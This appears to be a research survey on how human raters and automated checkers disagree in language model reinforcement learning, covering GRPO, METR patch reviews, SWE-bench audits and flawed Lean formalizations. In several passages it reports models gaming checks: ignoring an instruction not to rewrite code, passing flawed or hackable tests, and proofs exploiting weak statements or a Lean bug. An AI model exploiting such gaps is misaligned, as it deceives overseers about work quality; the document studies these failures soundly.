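# Settling disagreements between human raters and automated checkers in language model training

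## Raters, checkers and the kinds of conflict between them

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. Its rewards come from human raters and automated checkers. Raters judge outputs, either directly or through a second model trained to predict their judgments. Checkers run tests, compare answers, look up evidence or verify proofs. Raters and checkers often disagree about the same output, and developers then have to decide which verdict the policy should learn from.

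*Research Update* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a patch that passed automated tests but that human reviewers judged unfit to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, wrote a function for the open-source library stdlib-js that slices a string by grapheme clusters, the units a reader sees as single characters, such as a family emoji that a computer stores as several symbols. The person who had originally done the job had written 26 tests, with emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, and negative positions, and the model's code passed them all. METR's reviewers found that the core code was functionally identical to the human version, but that it was wordier, ignored a helper function the library already had, and came with thin tests and poor documentation. They guessed that a person would need fifteen minutes to fix the patch.

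Those reviewers were METR staff standing in for the maintainers who decide what a project accepts. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three other projects reviewed patches that had passed the tests and also rejected many.

### From a verdict to a change in the policy

Many training runs use a method named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out one round of it in four steps. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt. A program or a learned model assigns each output a reward. The procedure then standardizes the rewards within the group, which gives every output an advantage:

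$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of output *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The final step updates the policy's parameters to raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Real implementations also cap the size of each update and often penalize drift from a reference model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the model that popularized this style of training, used groups of sixteen outputs.

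To see the effect of a conflict, suppose the policy writes four patches for one bug. Patch A works and reads well, B works but no maintainer would accept it, and C and D are broken.

| Patch | Tests | Maintainer | Advantage with tests as reward | Advantage with maintainer as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

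With the tests as reward, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With the maintainer as reward, they are 0.25 and about 0.43. The advantage of B, the disputed patch, is positive under the tests and negative under the maintainer, so the choice of reward determines whether the policy learns to write more patches like B or fewer. The other three advantages change too, because each depends on the rewards of the whole group. A's advantage, for example, is larger when A is the only success. The maintainer's yes-or-no verdict also gives B the same reward as code that does not run at all, which is surely harsher than the maintainer would be if asked.

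How a conflict is settled can also determine whether the model learns anything from a prompt. If all four patches pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only gradient then comes from the drift penalty. A prompt whose patches all pass the tests is therefore useless for training on test results, but it may be very useful for training on the maintainer's judgments.

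None of the arithmetic depends on where the rewards came from. GRPO amplifies whatever the source of reward accepts, mistakes included.

### Four families of checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a checker. The simplest kind matches answers by extracting the final answer from an output, putting it into a standard form and comparing it with a reference answer. DeepSeek's training required the model to present its final maths answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. The comparison may work on text, on numbers within a tolerance, or on algebra, and the choice can affect which answers are accepted. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such programs, give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal, though a checker that compares strings may reject one of them.

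Execution checkers check an answer by running code. When the answer is itself code, they usually run unit tests, short programs that call the new code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Scripts that test an answer's form are also execution checkers. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model picks out hard constraints, such as a word limit, from an instruction, writes a Python script to test for each one and runs the scripts on the answer.

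The same system contains a retrieval checker. It takes two answers to one question, lists the factual claims on which they differ, writes queries about those claims, collects evidence from a search engine or a model's own memory, and scores each answer against that evidence. A language model carries out nearly all of these steps, so the verdict, though automatic, is much less mechanical than the result of a test run.

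Proof checkers work on mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. Gupta and Joshi classify these as execution, which is fair mechanically, but a proof covers every case in its statement, while a test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to include. The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement expresses the problem people had in mind.

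The case for using a checker wherever one exists is strong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and its scores are not swayed by flattery. The guide advises making the task verifiable if at all possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to verify this way.

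### Where human judgment enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people, usually at one remove. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the policy against the reward model. Typically the reward model learns from pairs. It assigns each output a number, and training adjusts those numbers until the gap between two outputs predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. During the reinforcement learning stage the policy maximizes

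$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the first term is the reward model's average score for output *y* on prompt *x*, and the second penalizes the policy π for moving away from its starting point. A larger β keeps it closer.

Reward models stand in for raters because training produces too many outputs for people to rate. DeepSeek's first reasoning run scored 512 outputs at each of 10,400 steps, a little over five million in all. Direct ratings therefore tend to be used to train the reward model or to judge a small sample. A reward model only predicts raters' judgments, so it can be wrong, and it may not even be trained on human ratings. For helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model to capture human preferences, but another DeepSeek model labeled the 66,000 preference pairs used to train it.

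Automated checkers also contain human judgment, because somebody wrote the reference answer, the unit tests or the formal statement. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, is a clear example. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each task comes from an issue that a project has already resolved, and its tests come from the pull request (the proposed change) that resolved it. Some tests fail before the human fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that a fix doesn't break something else. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that because such tests were written to validate one particular change, they can be too strict for a different but equally good fix. Conflicts between raters and checkers are thus quite often disagreements between one person's judgment today and another's from years ago, recorded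 in a test file, so it is slightly misleading to describe them as human against machine.

Modern recipes tend to use both kinds of reward. In its last reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek-R1 got rule-based rewards on maths, code and logic prompts and reward-model scores on general ones. When developers divide the prompts this way, hardly any output is judged both ways, so conflicts exist but never show up in the logs. METR's staff found the problem with the string-slicing patch only because they read code that had already passed the automated checks.

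### Counting errors

Measuring the errors of a source, whether a rater or a checker, requires a reference judgment, which is a careful verdict that everyone agrees to treat as the truth. A false positive is a wrong output that the source accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the source accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

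Youden's J combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

J equals the share of correct outputs a source accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. For example, a source that accepts 90 of 100 correct outputs and 20 of 100 wrong ones has a false negative rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 20% and a J of 0.7. A perfect source has a J of 1. A source that accepts everything never rejects a correct output, but its J is 0, the same as accepting outputs at random. A negative J means the source accepts a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

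J suits training because it is the difference in average reward between a correct output and a wrong one, here 0.9 minus 0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes what the two rewards have in common and leaves that gap. Rad and colleagues show that, for random errors, the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms. J does not show how many outputs were correct to begin with. If the policy gets only 100 of 1,000 outputs right, the same source accepts 90 correct outputs and 180 wrong ones, so two thirds of what it rewards is wrong.

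### Three causes of conflict

With one rater and one checker there are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker passes the output | Checker fails the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater accepts** | Agreement | Conflict: for example, a right answer in an unexpected format, or a persuasive wrong one |
| **Rater rejects** | Conflict: for example, a bug the tests miss, a good patch the rater misread, or working code nobody wants | Agreement |

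A rater and a checker can agree and still be wrong, because the same output can mislead both, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error. A conflict at least shows that something needs explaining. It can have three explanations, and each calls for a different fix.

The checker may be wrong. A string comparison that rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2" treats equal numbers as different, and a better comparison removes the conflict. Similarly, if a test suite misses a bug, better tests remove the conflict.

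The rater may be wrong. METR showed maintainers 47 human patches that their own projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. Some of the refusals may reflect changed standards or the artificial setting, but if the standard was the same, one of the two human verdicts must be wrong. Reward models also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues describe them favouring an answer for its length and style while overlooking its factual errors. The obvious remedy for a rater's mistake is more time, more expertise or a second opinion, while a reward model needs better training data.

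Both may also be right, but about different properties. The string-slicing function passed its tests because it returned the right characters, but the reviewers were also right that the patch didn't belong in the library. More tests of the function's behaviour would not have settled this. A difference between what a checker tests and what people wanted is a specification gap, and it remains even if the checker runs perfectly.

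Training can widen such a gap. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in 22,000 competition programs, rewarding it only for passing the unit tests. The prompt told the model to "correct the buggy code and not rewrite everything from scratch", but the reward did not take this instruction into account, and the model learned to rewrite everything from scratch. Its fixes passed more often, but they changed far more of the original program than human fixes did. No maintainer reviewed the rewrites, so the study does not show how many people would have rejected them.

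The line between a checker error and a specification gap depends on how one states the checker's job. Suppose a Lean proof is valid, but the formal statement leaves out a condition of the original problem. If the job was to certify the formal statement, the checker made no error and there is a specification gap. If the job was to certify a solution to the original problem, the same verdict is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about answer matching. They write that the intended reward "is already a choice", because a right answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as correct under one intention and as a false positive under another. It seems wise to state the checker's job before counting errors.

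### Why accuracy cannot settle a specification gap

When a conflict comes from a checker error or a rater error, it is sensible to find out which source is more accurate and trust that one. This method fails when the conflict comes from a specification gap, and a made-up example in which neither the rater nor the checker makes an error shows why.

If 60 of 100 patches work and 30 of those are also fit to merge, a checker that identifies working patches perfectly and a rater who identifies mergeable patches perfectly will disagree on 30 patches. When both are scored against mergeability, the rater has a J of 1. The checker has a J of about 0.57, because it accepts all 30 mergeable patches but also 30 of the other 70. When both are scored against working code, the checker has a J of 1 and the rater has 0.5, because the rater accepts only 30 of the 60 working patches. The property chosen as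 the reference therefore determines which of them scores higher. Collecting more data would only make the two scores more precise, and averaging the verdicts would reward a mixture of the properties that nobody had chosen.

Someone therefore has to decide which property the reward should measure. If the policy will write code for programming contests, passing the tests is probably all that matters. If it will send patches to busy maintainers, the fifteen minutes of tidying matters too, and a reward that ignores it trains the policy to leave that work to them. METR thinks it possible, though somewhat unlikely, that human standards for documentation and style will matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance. Following the advice to make tasks verifiable wherever possible still involves this decision, because choosing the verifiable version of a task determines which property is rewarded.

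Sometimes the specification leaves a choice open. In another of METR's stdlib-js tasks, the model wrote a function that applies an operation to each element of an array and then returns the array, while the human version returns nothing. Returning the array lets a programmer chain several calls together, but the instructions did not clearly favour either behaviour, and the tests did not check the return value. Neither a rater comparing the versions nor someone writing the missing test could have used the instructions to decide which was correct.

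## Why tests and code reviewers disagree

It is often possible to find out why tests and a reviewer disagree about code, because anyone can rerun the tests, change them or try a different patch. If a patch passes but a reviewer rejects it, the tests may be too weak, or the reviewer may care about something no test covers. If a patch fails but a reviewer thinks it is right, the tests most likely check for a requirement the programmer couldn't have known about.

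### Patches that pass and maintainers refuse

In METR's March 2026 study, four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for fairness. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub, on a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason.

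On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Some of this gap reflects strictness unrelated to AI, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. METR therefore divides the merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This adjustment narrows the gap to 24 points, and METR concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

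The adjustment is rough because it assumes that maintainers refuse good AI patches about as often as good human ones, and because it rests on only 47 human patches. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 54% would leave a gap of about 15 points, so the gap looks real. METR also got much the same result with a looser criterion, which counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

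Other features of the study could have skewed the results in either direction. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches. The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so I don't expect the exact rates to hold today.

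The reasons for refusal are more useful for diagnosis. Maintainers could say that a patch did not solve the issue, that it broke other code, or that it had quality problems, such as wordy code or code that did not meet the project's standards. Tests are supposed to catch the first two, so if the maintainer was right, the tests were too weak. Poor code that works indicates a specification gap. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the issue. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. When developers change models, they should probably check again why reviewers and tests disagree.

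METR's August 2025 study, the source of the string-slicing patch, was smaller and had worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing library hypothesis. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
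|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests in the patch | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests did far better on core functionality and hardly any better on the rest. Only four patches passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points and the exact figures mean little. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if the tests measured only behaviour, and it implies that stricter tests of behaviour would have removed few of the objections. The staff guessed that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do the whole job. Their lowest guess was fifteen minutes, for the string-slicing patch.

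Maintainers accepted a fair number of patches in March, but none survived review in August, partly because the August tasks were much bigger. The human versions changed over 500 lines on average in August, compared with about 17 in the March sample. The August reviewers also counted missing tests against a patch, which the March maintainers were told to ignore. Both of the August projects are large and mature, and a smaller project might well have merged some of this code.

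### Correct patches that tests reject

The March study hardly looked at the opposite conflict, in which tests reject a patch that maintainers would accept. For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%), though a sample this small cannot rule out a rate as high as 19%. METR also relied on the human screening behind SWE-bench Verified.

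OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this screening missed many flawed tasks. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The new audit covered the 138 of those that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. The audit found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

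The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which enforce details of one particular implementation. In a task from the code-analysis tool pylint, the tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original programmer created. That name isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with differently named functions fails before any checks run. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the others.

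A pass on a task like this can also be suspicious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On a task from the web framework Django, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the task description did not clearly ask for it.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, examined all 500 tasks alongside the discussions around them and found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 13.6%. The share was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

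METR's one issue in 27 and OpenAI's 59.4% do not really contradict each other. OpenAI picked tasks where flaws were likely and asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch. METR asked whether the tests had rejected one of the particular patches it showed to maintainers. A task can have an unfair test even if most of the patches written for it are bad.

### What two audits of one benchmark can disagree about

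SWE-bench Pro was meant to be the harder successor, with 731 public tasks and extra human-written requirements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models. Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the code. They could run tests, study past attempts and check whether an apparently missing requirement was obvious from nearby files. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five trained software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis, and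 sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers and the agent review differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This makes sense to me, because one correct patch that fails is enough to prove that a test is too strict, but no test suite covers everything, so reviewers have to judge how much untested behaviour makes one too weak. OpenAI regards the agent review as the more conservative. I read the gap of 49 tasks mostly as a difference in how readily the reviewers called a task flawed. It is not a margin of error around the true share of flawed tasks, because both reviews covered the same 286 tasks and neither could find a flaw in the other 445.

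A later overhaul, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found flaws well beyond those 286 and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). About half of the changes, though, dealt with faults in the grading set-up, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. Unstated requirements account for 141 tasks and weak tests for 34. In one of those 34, the tests for a new cache cover only its error paths, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

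Some task descriptions contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after the overhaul, so many of strong models' failures on the old version seem to have been caused by flaws in the tasks. The overhaul may also explain how three experts could miss so many flaws in SWE-bench Verified. A language model judge that studied failed attempts by strong agents flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of the instruction with the tests and the reference patch had missed. An unfair requirement is much easier to see when a reasonable fix fails it than when the only fix available is a reference patch that meets it.

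Flags from agents still need checking. Dan and colleagues had engineers examine all 200 tasks flagged in their final audits, and the engineers judged the complaint wrong in 45 of them.

### From benchmarks to training tasks

The OpenAI and METR studies examined benchmarks, where a bad test produces a wrong score. In a training set, a bad test produces a wrong reward each time the task comes up. The studies' percentages should not carry over directly to training sets, because OpenAI audited tasks it already had reason to doubt and people had screened or supplemented both benchmarks before release.

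The way the tasks are built does carry over. Developers of many training sets build tasks as SWE-bench does, from an issue and the tests of the pull request that resolved it. They usually require that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. This shows that the reference fix can earn the reward, but not that other correct patches can or that wrong ones can't. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes training tasks of this kind, reports tests whose expected output included the original programmer's typos.

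Training sets usually get less human screening than benchmarks, so one would expect them to have more flaws, and at least one does. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, an open training set, and a third person settled their disagreements. They found a mismatch in 44.3% of the tasks, compared with 13.6% in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Tests that require wording absent from the issue affected 15.9% of SWE-Gym and 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so the experts who screened the benchmark evidently caught most flaws of that sort.

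In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked each test assertion in SWE-Gym. Two language models judged whether the assertion could reject a correct patch. If either thought so, the models wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference on that point, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected the patch and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct work. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that the task left the point open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions, so 55% may be somewhat high.

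Two more audits focused on wrong patches that pass their tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) covered 17,861 tasks from three other training sets. An agent wrote deliberately wrong but plausible patches and scored them with the same program that computes the training reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared the behaviour of patches with that of the reference fix. These patches had all passed their tests, and developers had already used them to train coding agents.

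| Audit | Training tasks | Tests reject correct work | Tests accept wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym | 55% of tasks | 26% of passing patches |
| *Arctic-SWE* | R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE | 23% of tasks have tests that are too strict or off target; 7% more needed a rewritten issue | 30% of tasks |
| Rajan | SWE-smith and R2E-Gym | Not measured | 6.9% and 5.4% of passing patches that differ from the reference |

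The last column mixes different measurements. *Arctic-SWE* counts tasks on which a deliberately wrong patch can pass, which is little guide to how often an ordinary patch is wrong. Zhang and colleagues count patches that break something that worked before, and they could not decide about a further 37%. Rajan counts a patch only if it fails on a case described in the issue and a language model then judges the fix wrong. These different definitions could easily account for much of the spread between 5% and 26%. Language models also made most of the judgments in all three audits, although running the code provided some check on them.

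The audits do agree that tasks a model never solves are more likely to be broken. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of SWE-Gym tasks. Among the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct work, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same tendency in another training set. When a policy fails a task every time, the tests are worth reading before anyone concludes that the task is hard.

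Developers have started to treat checking and fixing training tasks and their tests as routine maintenance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes to its training environments during one run, and finding tasks with empty descriptions in open training sets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using models to screen tasks, including checking whether each task's tests accept equivalent correct implementations.

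### Diagnosing one disputed patch

When the tests and a reviewer disagree about a patch, a sensible first check, and the easiest, is to run the known-good solution, preferably more than once, and the original code in the same environment. If the known-good solution fails, or its result changes between runs, the set-up is at fault and the patch's result is meaningless. Dan and colleagues found a test that was bound to fail because the machine lacked a piece of software, and a test runner that started up to 128 processes on small files and crashed.

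If the reference solution passes the tests, that proves only that the tests can be passed. The solution itself may be flawed. Wang and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the merged fix used as the reference was incomplete or introduced a new bug.

The next step is to reread the task statement, ideally without looking at the reference fix, and write down what a competent programmer could take it to ask for. Sometimes there are two reasonable readings. An issue in MONAI, a medical imaging library, reports that a function mishandles arrays with zero dimensions, and illustrates the root cause with a plain integer. The hidden test also uses an integer. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, two models produced different readings, one that the issue was only about arrays, and the other that a fix which leaves integers broken misses the point. I don't think more rereading would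 settle this, so someone has to rewrite the statement or drop the task.

Tests and reviewers can disagree because the tests check a requirement that the task never stated. When tests reject a patch, this can be checked by finding the assertion that failed and seeing whether the task statement or the surrounding code determines what it checks. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue specifies an error but not its message, and the test requires the message's exact text. After Zhang and colleagues added one sentence with that text, a model that had failed all eight attempts passed seven of eight.

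When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, they followed a good rule for such additions, which was that the statement must include any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix achieves it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the new text, and they kept the edit only if that solution passed.

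If the patch passed the tests but the reviewer says it misbehaves, the next step is to ask the reviewer for an input on which the patch gives a result that the task statement or existing behaviour rules out. If the reviewer can supply one, the tests were too weak, and the input can become a new test once the known-good solution passes it. If nobody can find one, the reviewer may have misread the patch or may be objecting to something other than its behaviour.

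Some reviewers' objections don't belong in the reward because they have little to do with the patch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests by AI agents, separates the agents' own failures from rejections that came from the project's workflow or had no documented reason. A policy can't learn anything useful from being penalized for those rejections, but it could respond to an objection about style or documentation. If the developer wants it to, the requirement should go into the task statement as well as the reward, and something other than the existing tests will have to score it.

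## Why proof, answer and retrieval checkers disagree with people

Proof checkers compare an output with a formal statement, answer checkers compare it with an answer key, and retrieval checkers compare it with the evidence a search finds. People usually judge something broader, such as whether the problem is solved or the claim is true. Sometimes checkers disagree with people because the comparison is wrong, which is common in answer checkers. But people can also reject the result of a correct comparison because the statement, key or evidence was faulty.

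### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Before Lean can check a proof, a person or a model has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement, and Lean cannot check that translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.

The problem is about an endless string W of the letters a and b that repeats itself. Its smallest period is N, which means that shifting the string by N places leaves it unchanged and no smaller shift does. The task is to prove that W contains enough short patterns of a certain kind. The formal version expressed the condition on smaller shifts as

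$$\forall N' < N,\ \neg\,\text{Periodic}(W, N')$$

or, in words, "for every natural number N′ below N, W does not have period N′". In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a string by 0 places never changes it. Every string therefore has period 0, and no string can meet the condition. The whole proof can go like this:

1. Take N′ = 0, which is smaller than N.
2. By the condition, W does not have period 0.
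3. But W does have period 0, so the assumptions contradict each other.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim about patterns.

The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but a mathematician would reject it as a solution to the problem because it has nothing to do with patterns and would prove the opposite claim equally well. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

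*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mechanical test for this fault, which is to replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and see whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The test was prompted by a formal version of an entry in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, whose translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful. Someone found the contradiction only when reviewing the proof.

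Other mistranslations make a problem impossible, or easier than it should be. One competition problem gives 997 points in a plane and asks for a proof that the midpoints between them include at least 1,991 different points. An early formal version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the formal statement is false and no policy could earn the reward. Another problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. Some formal versions leave out the equality cases, so a policy could earn full reward without finding them.

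### How common mistranslations are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings, most of them warnings. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what its author intended. In 398 cases the checks proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

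Variants of the same benchmark count separately, so neither number is an error rate. Just over half of the 398 cases come from one benchmark, ProverBench, and nearly all of those appear to involve axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The checks would also miss many errors of meaning. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to look for such errors in 92 problems, it found 91% of the known ones, but only 24% of its flags were right.

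*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, gives a better guide to how often formal statements fail to match their sources. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but an audit of 100 statements still found 14 that did not match. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. A model trained on these 100 statements could therefore never earn a reward on four of them, and on at most three it might be rewarded for a proof that doesn't answer the original question. Statements that a model translates in bulk for training, with little human review, probably match their sources less often.

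Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 mistranslations so far. In about 83% of them, the translator got a clearly stated problem wrong. In others, the original problem was flawed. Erdős problem 978, as published, is to determine whether a certain property holds infinitely often. Several attempts to formalize it showed that it needed further conditions, including that a parameter *k* is greater than 3 and not a power of two. Mathematicians often leave out such conditions because their readers will supply them.

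When automated provers succeed on statements in the collection, manual inspection mostly finds that the statements were mistranslated. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, but not to dismiss the proof, much as a task that a policy always fails is a good reason to reread the tests. AI systems now settle famous open problems, and the collection has helped to confirm some of the results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. People had written the formal statement of the conjecture before the counterexample appeared, so nobody could have worded it to fit the counterexample.

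### When experts disagree about what the question was

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, and AI systems have been working through them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier run in which an agent tried 353 formal statements of these problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements covered seven problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously settled. Two of the other three remain open, because the agent had resolved only some parts or a variant.

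The seventh, problem 741, depends partly on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Lean can certify both results, but it can't determine which meaning Erdős intended.

The first AI solution to problem 728 ran into similar trouble. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the published wording was vague, and the solution settled one reading of it. Participants in an online forum then agreed on the reading they thought Erdős had intended, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover it. Written accounts of problem 124 differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the AI system Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement contained an unnecessary assumption, Aristotle's proof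 did not rely on it, and the problem was proved. Neither account disputes that the proof is valid.

If a mathematician doubts a proof that the kernel has accepted, the kernel is very likely right that the formal statement follows, provided it actually checked the proof. Some older versions of Lean had a bug that could make Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed because of it. A separate program, Comparator, now guards against such failures by replaying the whole proof through the kernel and requiring the statement to match a trusted copy exactly.

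The mathematician should be presumed right about whether the formal statement matches what people meant, and should be able to name the missing condition or the extra case. If the original wording allows several readings, someone has to pick one before training starts. For ambiguous problems in their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the version that best captured the spirit of the question, which was usually the hardest version.

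A failed check is much weaker evidence than a passed one. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may have a correct argument and still fail to formalize it, often because the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks. If a mathematician thinks an informal argument is sound, the lack of a Lean proof is hardly a reason to call it wrong.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

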